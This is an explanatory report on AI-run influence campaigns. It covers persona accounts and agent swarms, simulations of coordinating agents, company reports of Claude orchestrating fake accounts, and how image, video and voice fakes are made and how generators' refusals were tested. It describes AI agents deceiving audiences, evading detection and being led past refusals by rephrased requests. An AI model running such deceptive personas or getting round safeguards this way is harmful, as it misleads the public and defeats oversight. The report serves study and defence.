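# AI agents, fake media and the manipulation of social media recommendation algorithms

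## The parts of an AI-run influence campaign

An influence operation is an organised effort to change a target audience's opinions or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a supposed former pupil falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual abuse. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real former pupil whose name the account used denied being the man in the video and said nothing of the kind had happened. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tied the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has used fake whistleblowers before, according to Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published two weeks later by the Council on Foreign Relations.

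A fake video does nothing by itself. Some account has to post it, a platform's software has to put it in front of people, and those people have to watch it and think or act differently afterwards. The full chain runs like this:

1. An operator sets a goal.
2. AI agents, or human staff, plan the campaign and write posts.
3. Generative models make images, video or audio.
4. Accounts under the operator's control publish the material and react to it.
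5. A recommender system decides which users see it, and how prominently.
6. Real people see it.
7. Some of them may change an opinion or do something they would not otherwise have done.

Campaigns can skip steps. An operation with human writers has no agents in it, and plenty of operations use no generated pictures at all.

### The terms, in one invented example

A property developer who wants a town to accept a shopping centre on its playing fields is advertising if he argues for it under his own name. If he hires a firm to make it seem that the townspeople want the shopping centre, he is the operator of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses much the same definition, which covers deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that conceal the identity or intentions of the people behind them. Neither definition requires the content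 to be false, so the developer's campaign could use genuine photographs of litter on the playing fields.

The firm could write its posts by hand or with a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to a request and then stops. An AI agent is a language model that uses memory and tools to pursue a goal it has been given, choosing and carrying out one action after another on its own. In the town, an agent might read the local discussion group, post a comment, save the replies and try a different argument the next morning. An AI swarm is a group of many such agents that keep separate, lasting identities and pursue the same campaign goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the agents must also vary their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms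 respond, work with minimal human oversight and be able to operate on several platforms.

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or altered by a generative model. The developer's picture of the finished shopping centre counts, even if it is honestly labelled. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say, such as a clip of the mayor admitting that the playing fields are contaminated. The Texas video was a deepfake of the former pupil, who told Lead Stories he supposed somebody had made it from his Facebook pictures. Provenance marking is signed metadata or a watermark that records how a media file was made.

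The firm then needs accounts that pose as townspeople. A persona account presents an invented person or organisation as real, such as "Margaret", a retired nurse who has lived by the playing fields for forty years. If Margaret and thirty similar accounts, all run from one office, agree with each other under the council's announcement, that is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or that they are connected. The term also covers real people, such as thirty of the developer's employees who post under their own names but conceal that their employer asked them to. The developer is paying for astroturfing, which means making a centrally organised campaign look like spontaneous public support.

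Engagement is the set of recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, watch time, blocks and reports. Fake engagement comes from controlled or paid accounts and is meant to make a post look popular or unpopular. For example, the firm's accounts can like Margaret's post and report the post of the neighbour who objects to the plan. The firm does this to influence the recommender system, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. Recorded reactions are part of the reason two neighbours who follow the same accounts can see different posts at the top of the same app. Schroeder and colleagues describe older coordinated inauthentic behaviour as posting often and inflating engagement until the platform's algorithm made the material more visible.

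### From troll farms to agents

In the 2010s, operators could use troll farms, which employed people to post under invented identities, or bots, which were simple programs that posted automatically. According to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), bots could repeat a slogan endlessly but broke easily and could hardly hold a conversation, while people were more plausible but slow, expensive and hard to scale up.

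The best-known troll farm, Russia's Internet Research Agency, faced those limits on Twitter in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution against calling the operation a plain failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust.

Russian operators also borrowed credibility from others. According to Brandt, they used a false persona to place articles with real alternative news sites in 2016, had unwitting freelance journalists write for a Russian front in 2020, and paid prominent American influencers in 2024. None of this needed AI, and the practice has continued since AI arrived.

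From about 2023 language models took over much of the drafting. They made fluent text easy to produce in almost any language and in the tone of a given community. By October 2026, when it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI had been reporting on this kind of misuse for two and a half years. One of the two operations in that report still relied heavily on older methods. Russian operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who seem not to have known whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT for such things as fake leaked documents.

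Around 2025, operators began connecting language models to memory, tools and platform accounts. A model set up this way can write a post and also choose which account publishes it and when.

### How much of the work the AI does

Operators can delegate work to AI at three levels: the AI drafts content, decides which account does what, or runs the whole cycle of planning, making content, posting it, reading the response and revising the plan. Journalists tend to describe all three as "AI-powered".

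Drafting text is now a familiar use of AI in influence campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how four users produced content for Russian state media with Claude, the company's AI model. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had it turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it for on-screen captions and voice-over scripts. The newsrooms otherwise worked as before, but Claude did the work of a sub-editor, so one staff member could produce far more.

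The clearest example of an AI deciding which account does what is a case from 2025. A commercial service, apparently working for clients in several countries, ran bot accounts with political personas in at least four campaigns. Anthropic's model Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and native language. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, Claude also acted as an "orchestrator", deciding when an account would comment on, like or re-share a real user's post.

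Software can manage fake accounts while people still make some of the decisions. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a commercially sold platform, built with Claude, that controlled about a thousand fake X accounts and targeted voters in Malaysia. The platform was heavily automated, but its users controlled it through dashboards, where they set how many artificial views each target should receive.

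A one-person operation in Bangladesh came closer to running by itself. A script prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. The operator's system turned the output into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos for YouTube a month or more ahead. Anthropic calls the operation semi-autonomous. Because the batches and timetable were fixed, it worked more like a scheduled production process than an agent that chooses each action based on the results of the last.

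Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could run the whole cycle of an influence campaign, using two scenarios and 70 success criteria. The digest *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the model did better than its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps. It could not yet manage personas and networks effectively or coordinate the delivery of content on its own. The fully trained version refused both tasks at the start, so the finding about ability presumably comes from a version without that safety training. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may already be out of date.

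In the cases known so far, people set the goal, however much of the work they delegated to AI. Anthropic traced its Iranian cases to named state propaganda institutions, and one of the users there described his colleagues' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director". *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives even used ChatGPT to write progress updates for their bosses, a clear sign of a human chain of command. These cases are a skewed sample, because AI companies find what passes through their own services and would miss an operator who runs a downloadable model on private machines.

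### Output, displayed views, reach and effect

Reports about a campaign often fail to distinguish between four quantities. Output is what the campaign made. Displayed views are the view count the platform shows on a post. Reach is the number of real people who saw the post. Effect is how the post changed those people's opinions or behaviour. A large figure for one is weak evidence that the next is also large.

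A campaign's output is the easiest part to establish, because posts leave traces and AI companies hold records of what their models wrote. But output and effort are both poor guides to reach. The Bangladeshi operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, yet Anthropic found no evidence that the material spread beyond the channels and profiles that posted it. OpenAI's August 2026 case centred on a sham Israel-based think tank, whose website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI considered the operation unusually elaborate but its audiences relatively small.

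Operators can inflate a post's displayed view count, so the count may not reflect its real audience. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The size of the gap between displayed views and real audience is less certain. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, compares displayed counts near 200,000 with an estimate of a few thousand real users, which it credits to Mother Jones. If that second-hand estimate is right, the displayed counts were tens of times larger than the real audience.

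The audience figures for the Texas video need the same care. Brandt wrote that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. In *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*, Koithan (2026) cited the New York Times in putting the group's deepfakes of the candidate at close to a million views. X publicly shows the number of views but not the number of viewers, so both figures are probably view counts, which can include several views by one person and many by a bot.

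Platforms hold the best records of a campaign's reach, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) examined a popular story that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced large numbers of propaganda bots. Much of the apparent support for this story was people saying that social media felt more pleasant. Shrinking access to platform data made the story harder to check.

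Some investigators grade how far a campaign spreads rather than count its audience. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which sorts operations by how far their material travels between platforms and communities, so an operation can get a higher grade with very few viewers. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform in Category Two, which means that material appeared on several platforms but there was no evidence that it spread into authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on multiple channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although Anthropic saw no sign of a wider audience.

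Effect is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires comparing what people did after seeing the material with what they would have done without it. Even an exact count of viewers can't show what they would have done otherwise. IO Factory, a simulation built by Olejnik and colleagues, shows what a complete record would involve. Simulated operators post on a simulated platform, in runs of up to 100,000 agents. A post can affect a simulated civilian only if the feed makes it visible, the civilian encounters it, and the software logs the encounter as an exposure. A language model then assesses the exposure, and a fixed rule determines whether the civilian's attitude changes and by how much.

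The researchers also run a matched baseline with the operators removed, and compare:

directional lift = movement toward the campaign's target with operators − the same movement without operators

Subtracting the baseline removes the drift in opinion that would have happened anyway. The size of the lift depends on the update rule the researchers chose, and they present the lift as a property of the simulated population, not as an estimate of real persuasion. Measuring the effect on real voters requires finding or creating a comparison group that did not see the material.

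## How a group of AI agents plans, posts and adapts

Outsiders can see a campaign's posts but rarely the decisions behind them, so researchers have built artificial social networks, filled them with AI agents and recorded every step. Most of the public evidence on how a group of agents could run a campaign together comes from two of these simulations and one commercial service that Anthropic caught using its model in 2025.

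### One turn of the cycle

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For it to pass as a lasting member of a social network, the software around it has to supply, with each request, a description of its persona, a record of what it has done and a view of what others are posting. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built their agents this way, giving each one a persona, a memory and an action policy that combines the persona and memory with the current feed.

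Suppose an agent of this kind runs the account of Margaret, the invented nurse who welcomes the shopping centre. One turn goes roughly like this:

1. The agent observes its feed. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues it gets up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half picked at random from the rest.
2. It consults its persona and memory, so that Margaret still remembers living by the playing fields for forty years and does not repeat yesterday's argument word for word.
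3. It chooses an action, such as writing a post, commenting, re-sharing, following someone or staying silent.
4. The model writes any text the action needs, and the software publishes it.
5. At the next turn the agent reads the response, meaning the re-shares and comments on its earlier posts.
6. It revises. If Margaret's post about parking fell flat and her post about jobs for school-leavers drew replies, the agent writes more about jobs.

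IO Factory, the simulation that Olejnik and colleagues built, adds a check between choosing an action and posting. The model proposes one action from a permitted list, and a separate request produces the text. The software then rejects the proposal if the account lacks permission, if the current phase of the campaign doesn't allow the action, or if the account could not have seen the post it would be replying to.

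The sixth step separates an adapting agent from a scheduler. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies strategic communications, tested how far ready-made services could automate a set of fake accounts. After setup, the system wrote posts, made pictures and short videos, and published them on every platform in the experiment without human help. The centre calls this a closed loop, but the process ends when the software logs what it has published, and no step uses the audience's reactions to change the next post.

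Even in a simulation, the model may control less of an agent's behavior than it appears to. Orlando and colleagues describe their agents as selecting actions autonomously, but their technical appendix explains that a random number generator governed action selection while the model generated the content. The agents' logged explanations refer to particular posts to re-share, so the model apparently influenced which posts they supported, though chance seems to have determined how often they acted. The results are therefore better evidence of whom the agents supported and what they wrote than of how actively they would promote a cause.

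### What a coordinating agent adds

Thirty agents that each run a fake persona like Margaret could easily contradict one another or all make the same point on the same evening. To prevent this, a coordinating agent collects reports from the others and sends back guidance. It has no public account of its own.

In IO Factory this agent is called the manager. It receives summaries of the campaign's phase, recent activity on the platform, openings the operators could use, and how far the audience's attitudes have moved. It then sends private directives to the agents that post. A directive can influence what an agent proposes next, but the proposal still has to pass the same checks. The campaign has ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Near the end, the manager can send the campaign back to an earlier phase if it has missed its goal.

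The simulated manager can see at least a summary of how much readers currently trust the town council. A manager in a real campaign could count likes and replies but could not look up readers' trust, so the simulation probably makes the manager look better at adapting than a real one would be.

Orlando and colleagues had the agents coordinate from the bottom up. Every five rounds, the agents running the campaign entered a private channel and received figures on how their recent posts had performed. Each agent then made three recommendations. A separate agent, the orchestrator, grouped similar recommendations, counted each group and returned the five most common as the plan for the next five rounds.

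The agents settled on much the same plan each time: boost posts that are already doing well, keep the message consistent, talk to receptive users, promote one another and repeat shared phrases. Orlando and colleagues point out that this closely resembles real influence operations. It also resembles ordinary marketing advice, which is common in language models' training data, so the agents may not have worked out the plan themselves.

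### The argument that swarms are a new threat

The *Science* article by Schroeder and colleagues, published in January 2026, argues that groups of AI agents could remove the limits of human-run campaigns all at once. One operator could run thousands of personas that adapt to their surroundings and occasionally synchronise with a central node. The agents could map a social network, find the communities most open to a message and write for each in its own style of language. By varying their wording and posting times, they could evade detectors that look for accounts that behave too similarly. They could test huge numbers of message variants on live audiences and copy the most successful ones faster than people could. They could also stay active in a community around the clock for as long as it took to shift its conversation.

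The main harm the article describes is false consensus. People judge what is normal, and partly what is true, by what others seem to think, which is sensible only if the others made up their minds independently. Support from fifty neighbours who each came to favour the shopping centre is evidence about the plan, but on a screen it looks the same as support from fifty accounts run by one operator, which reflects only one opinion. The article then describes less direct harms. Tailored abuse could drive critics out of public life, users could retreat into private groups, and doubts about courts and electoral commissions could grow until a postponed election seemed acceptable.

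There was already evidence for some of the premises by January 2026, though the examples Schroeder and colleagues cite did not involve swarms. They include laboratory experiments in which language models shifted people's deep-seated beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicated articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently to get them into the training data of AI models.

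The article's claims about swarms themselves are forecasts. It describes the routes to harm as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where feeds, advertising markets and moderation reward coordinated messages of unclear origin. It predicts weaker effects where platforms reduce those rewards, or where people move to smaller communities and rely on verified outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act if users start to leave, though the article predicts that they will contain the problem rather than eliminate it.

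Nine months later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Their paper, which concerns Africa and shares two authors with the *Science* article, sets out four levels of capability:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many persona accounts keep distinct identities, but people still largely direct them.
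3. Agents respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, a level the paper treats as speculative.

The paper predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come before full swarms. People would provide local knowledge, judgement and accounts that are already trusted, while the models would translate and write posts in large numbers. The paper also qualifies the forecast that agents could address every community in its own idiom, because language models perform worse in many African languages than in English and can write a grammatical sentence that gets the local politics wrong. The shortage of data in small languages also weakens moderation and detection software, so speakers of those languages are only partly protected.

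### Ten operators and forty ordinary users

Orlando and colleagues tested one part of this forecast, that agents would coordinate without a person directing them. Their network had 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that at first only they knew. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users who had discussed the 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's message and half against it.

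The researchers compared three settings, running each one three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators shared a goal but did not know who else was working for it. In the second, they also received their teammates' names. In the third, they had the names and held the vote described above.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Teammates named | Group voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
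| Share of operators' comments that went to other operators | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Similarity of operators' posts (ordinary agents: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

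The first column shows that operators who had not been told who their teammates were still re-shared a teammate 82% of the time. Picking accounts at random would have given about 18%, because nine of the other 49 accounts were teammates. The operators were all looking for posts that praised the candidate, and the hashtag, which only they knew at the start, would have helped them recognize each other.

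When the operators knew their teammates, they were almost entirely loyal to one another, and voting did not increase that loyalty. Orlando and colleagues conclude that simply revealing who is on the team can produce nearly as much coordination as group deliberation. But in their appendix, they describe the prompt for the second setting as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" along with the names, although they write in the main text that the agents had no explicit coordination guidelines. If the appendix is right, the rise from 0.82 to 0.96 can't be credited to the names alone. The group was also so small that voting could barely have raised the score above 0.96.

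The campaign had a more modest effect on the 40 ordinary agents. They re-shared each operator post about 59% more often under group voting than under a shared goal alone, but did not comment more often. The researchers also measured audience diversity as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a higher score means that interactions are spread more evenly across accounts. The score barely changed, which suggests that the extra re-shares came from much the same spread of users as before.

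Some opponents of the campaign also adopted its hashtag. They did so fastest under group voting, but they needed many more exposures than sympathisers, more than 80% of whom had adopted it after seeing ten operator posts. As Orlando and colleagues note, using a hashtag does not mean agreeing with it.

The researchers ran each setting only three times, which they considered too few for significance tests on the network measures. They did report strong statistical significance for similarity of wording and overlap in re-shares, but those tests count every pair of posts or agents as a separate observation. Agents in the same run react to one another, so the tests overstate the amount of independent evidence. The difference between 1.02 and 1.19 re-shares, in particular, could be due to chance.

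Half of the simulated feed was a random sample of posts from accounts the agent did not follow. A burst of re-shares within the group could not push a post up in that half, though it might on a real platform whose feed favours popular posts. The experiment may therefore understate what coordination can achieve in this respect.

These agents wrote far more alike than the ordinary users did, and became slightly more alike as coordination increased. This fits poorly with the *Science* article's forecast that swarms will be hard to spot because their members write and behave differently from one another. Nobody had asked the agents to hide, though, so a campaign that tried to avoid detection might behave differently.

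### A thousand operators and ten thousand civilians

IO Factory is much larger and instead measures how attitudes move in a simulated population. Its team overlaps with that of the *Science* article, so the forecast and this attempt to model it are not independent. Each main comparison used 13 matched pairs of runs. Every run had 10,000 simulated civilians, and one run in each pair added 1,000 operator agents and the manager.

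Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. For each recorded exposure, a language model acting as a judge rates the post, and the update rule changes the civilian's score by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The factors are:

- p, how persuasive the judge finds the post
- τ, how much the civilian trusts its source
- u, a weight for how readily this civilian changes
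- r, a weight for repetition
- λ, the rate at which this attitude can change
- d, the direction in which the post pushes
- γ, the judge's confidence in its reading

The software adds Δ to the old score and keeps the result between 0 and 10. Each repeat of an item counts for less, down to a floor ρₘᵢₙ: r = max(ρₘᵢₙ, ρⁿ), where ρ is a decay factor and n is the number of times the civilian has already encountered the item.

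As an example with invented values, suppose a post attacking the council has p = 0.5, τ = 0.6, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1, d = −1 and γ = 0.8. The civilian's trust falls by 0.024, from 5 to 4.976. If ρ is 0.5 and the floor is below 0.5, a second encounter with the same post lowers trust by another 0.012.

The directional lift introduced in the previous section then compares the two runs in a pair:

L = q × [(A_end − A_start) − (B_end − B_start)]

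A is the civilians' average score in the run with operators, and B is their average score in the matched run without operators. The sign q is +1 if the campaign aims to raise the score and −1 if it aims to lower it. For example, if a campaign aims to lower trust, and average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.564 with operators and from 5.0 to 4.9 without them, the lift is −1 × (−0.436 + 0.1) = 0.336.

That is the shift Olejnik and colleagues found for a campaign to lower trust in public institutions, though the starting values here are invented. In a separate set of runs, a campaign with two aims raised support for eating insects by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130. All three shifts were statistically significant across the 13 pairs. Comparing these pairs is sounder than comparing pairs of agents within a run.

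Part of this result follows from the rule. The operators write posts that push in the campaign's direction, and d makes the civilian's score move in that direction. The other factors only change the size of the step. A civilian can ignore a post or barely react to it, but under the rule a clumsy post can't annoy them into moving the other way. Once the operators reach enough civilians with posts that the judge rates as relevant and persuasive, some movement towards the target is close to guaranteed, unless other civilians' posts cancel it out.

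Doubling λ doubles every step in a civilian's score until the score reaches the end of the scale. The judge's decisions also affect the scores. In the campaign against public institutions, 90.4% of the processed exposures changed a civilian's score, compared with 29.3% for insects and 33.5% for Russia. Some of that campaign's larger lift may reflect how many posts the judge could count as being about public institutions. The reported runs used a single model, Gemma 4 31B, so the same model apparently wrote and judged the posts.

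Other findings are less predetermined, because they depend on how material moved through the network. Support for eating insects and trust in Russia shifted by almost the same amount, yet by the end the civilians were writing nearly three times as many posts about Russia. In this model, a campaign can evidently move scores without getting people to talk about its subject. The civilians also grew more divided, which the average does not show. In the runs about public institutions, the measure of how widely their scores were spread ended at 4.714 with operators and 3.865 without them.

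The baseline has neither operators nor a manager, so the lift measures the effect of the whole campaign and can't show how much the manager contributed. To isolate the value of coordination, the researchers would need runs with 1,000 operators and no manager.

The ratio of operators to ordinary users is also unusually high. IO Factory had one operator for every ten civilians, and Orlando and colleagues used one for every four ordinary users. By contrast, the commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters had about a thousand fake accounts for an entire country.

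### Whether simulated audiences say anything about people

Both audiences are simulated, and a model imitating a voter may react quite differently from a real voter. In IO Factory, the update rule, rather than the simulated civilians themselves, determines how their opinions change. In the smaller simulation, a model that adopted a hashtag after a few exposures may have been continuing a pattern in its feed, without anything like persuasion taking place.

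The researchers largely accept this. Olejnik and colleagues make no claim about real persuasion. They treat the judge's ratings as measurements that nobody has yet checked against human ratings, and they warn that another model might write different posts and produce different results. Orlando and colleagues list their small network, single model, three repetitions and single hashtag as limits. They plan to compare their agents with data from verified operations, which would at least show whether the simulated operators behave like known ones.

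The objection is strong for any claim about the audience. A lift of 0.336 does not measure how many voters a campaign would win, which is better studied through experiments on people. The objection is weaker for claims about the operators, because the operators of a real AI-run campaign would also be language models. When Orlando's agents re-share their teammates' posts and repeat the same phrases, they show what at least one model does when given such a goal.

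Schroeder and colleagues make a related argument for simulation. Defenders can't inspect a hostile swarm's decisions, so simulating swarms may be the only reliable way to study their behavior and test detectors against them. This requires the simulated operators and platform to be realistic, but not the audience.

The platforms in both simulations offered the operators little resistance, with no reports of moderators removing their accounts in the middle of a campaign. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos Preview with reduced safety training on a mock platform with moderation and opponents who pushed back. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model met 59.5% of the criteria in a scenario about suppressing turnout and 42.1% in one about inflaming social divisions. The earlier Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Coordination was a weak point in Anthropic's test, although Orlando's agents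 had coordinated readily on an older model. The most likely reason is that re-sharing teammates' posts in a network of 50 is far easier than sustaining a campaign against resistance.

### The nearest real case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a model directing persona accounts on real platforms. It describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether and how each persona would react to real users' posts. It also wrote the replies, produced prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

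This closely matches the first four steps of the cycle, but the last two are harder to find. Anthropic describes Claude making decisions about other people's posts, but gives no example of Claude reading the responses to its own posts and adjusting its approach. On the four-level scale, the service belongs on the second level, with some features of the third. Anthropic's word for this kind of use is "semi-autonomously".

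The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. That figure could include users who received a single like from a persona and never noticed. None of the content went viral, but Anthropic believes the operator instead wanted sustained engagement in support of moderate political views, so this is weak evidence that the service failed its clients. The narratives looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state.

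Orlando's simulated agents mostly amplified one another, whereas the service's personas spent much of their effort on real users. In an analysis published by NATO StratCom COE, Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts, compared newer fake accounts with those from 2018 to 2023. The newer ones interacted less with each other and more with verified or widely followed accounts, often by commenting under their posts. Cyabra attributes the change to AI, although it is hard to tell from outside what software runs an account. If the pattern is general, Orlando's simulation resembles older operations more than current ones in this respect.

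As of early December 2026, no published case shows AI agents running a campaign's whole cycle, from planning to revision, with little human direction. Two operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report each met part of that description. The fake-news operation in Bangladesh needed little supervision, but it worked in fixed batches. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement used a shared agent that had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still updated its instructions, and a committee approved its output.

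No one has documented such a swarm, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a cruder campaign, because a swarm that worked as forecast would look from outside like a crowd of unconnected people. In the 2025 case, the proof that a model was choosing the likes and comments came from the AI company's records.

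## Making fake images, video and audio

An agent that runs a persona account usually gets its pictures by sending a written description to a separate generator, as Claude did for the commercial service that Anthropic caught in 2025. Human operators use the same generators, often through an ordinary app.

### From a prompt to a picture or clip

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from random static. To train one, engineers mix noise into captioned pictures in varying amounts and have the model estimate what they added:

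noisy picture = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

When a is 1, the picture is unchanged, and when a is 0, only noise remains. At a = 0.25, the picture has half its original strength and the noise has 0.87 of its full strength. The captions let the model connect words with the picture under the noise.

Making a new picture runs this process backwards:

1. A text encoder, itself a language model, converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning.
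2. The software fills a grid with random noise.
3. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the grid, taking the prompt into account.
4. The software removes part of that noise and returns to step 3, often dozens of times.
5. A decoder expands the finished grid, which is a compressed picture, into pixels.

Many generators make the estimate in step 3 twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference:

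estimate used = without + g × (with − without)

Setting g above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, usually at some cost in variety.

A video generator has to keep objects consistent from one frame to the next, so it removes noise from the whole clip at once instead of working frame by frame. Because a whole clip contains a lot of data, LTX-Video, a model from Lightricks, first compresses it by a factor of 192 and then relates every part of the compressed clip to every other part (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, *Synthetic Realities*, 2025). Google's Veo 3 also generates background sound and dialogue with matching lip movements.

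Generation can start from images or video as well as text. Image-to-video generation animates a still picture. Outpainting extends footage beyond the edges of the frame, so it could add a crowd to a real shot of ten people protesting about the playing fields.

### Cloning a voice and fitting it to real footage

A typical voice-cloning system has learned from recordings of many speakers how voices differ. To imitate a mayor's voice, one part of the system converts a recording of her into numbers that describe her pitch, tone and accent. A second part uses those numbers and a new script to produce a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies sound at each moment. A third part converts the chart into audible speech. Some newer systems skip the chart and predict short units of sound one after another, much as a language model predicts words.

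Lip-sync software then fits the speech to existing video. It finds the mayor's face in each frame and removes the area around the mouth. A model redraws that area to match the new audio, using other frames as a guide to what she looks like, and the software blends the patch back in. Her eyes, hands and the council chamber behind her are real, so a viewer could notice a mistake only in the small area around her mouth.

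### What a fake costs

In January 2024 some American voters received an automated phone call in a fake version of President Biden's voice. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. In September 2025 OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 as a free app, which typically made a ten-second clip in under five minutes. A subscription to Google's best image generator cost $19.99, and users could make up to two images a day for free, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025).

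Operators with their own hardware pay only for computing. LTX-Video can make five seconds of fairly low-resolution video in two seconds on an H100, a chip built for data centres. Even if the chip cost ten dollars an hour to rent, the clip would cost about half a cent.

These figures leave out failed attempts. The five designers who made the clips for *Synthetic Realities* generated several candidates for each one and kept the best. At these prices, the time a person spends choosing probably costs more than generating the candidates. Choosing may not take long, though. In October 2026, a Gizmodo reporter's first try at making an election fake produced a plausible photograph of a man throwing away ballots (Pearl, 2026, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*).

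### Refusals, limits on real people and visible marks

Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by refusing some requests, restricting pictures of real people and marking what their generators produce. OpenAI turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of the two main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 US election, according to figures cited by Greene and colleagues (2025). That count does not include any similar requests that got through.

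NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and sells safety testing to AI developers, has repeatedly measured which requests generators fail to block. Its analysts ask a generator to illustrate false claims that are already circulating.

| Date of test | Generator | Medium | Share of false claims illustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grok | Images | 16 of 20 |
| 2024 | Midjourney | Images | 9 of 20 |
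| 2024 | DALL-E | Images | 2 of 20 |
| October 2025 | Sora 2 | Video | 16 of 20 |
| December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Images | 30 of 30 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's new image generator | Images | 80% |

The 2024 round tested three generators on the same claims, so their results can be compared. Later rounds used different claims, so the results can't show a trend.

For *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested the video generator on the 20 most recent claims in NewsGuard's database, after setting aside six about named public officials, which Sora's rules were meant to block. Sora produced 11 videos at the first request and five more after the analysts rephrased refused requests. Most looked like news broadcasts. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian operations, including three about fraud in Moldova's elections. If it had refused all six excluded claims, the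 rate would have been 16 of 26, or 62%, instead of 16 of 20, or 80%. The sample is also so small that chance alone could put the rate off by ten points or more.

Sora's limits on depicting real people worked better. Sora blocked the analysts' requests for videos of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. It once produced a video of a man who resembled Volodymyr Zelensky, but the same request failed five days later.

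Every Sora video carried a moving visible watermark, which people could remove. Three Sora clips that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters still had the watermark, but they drew millions of views and many users appeared to believe they were real.

In the December test for *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025), Nano Banana Pro illustrated every claim, including claims about politicians.

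OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and ended access for outside software on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a change of priorities, so the shutdown was not a safety measure.

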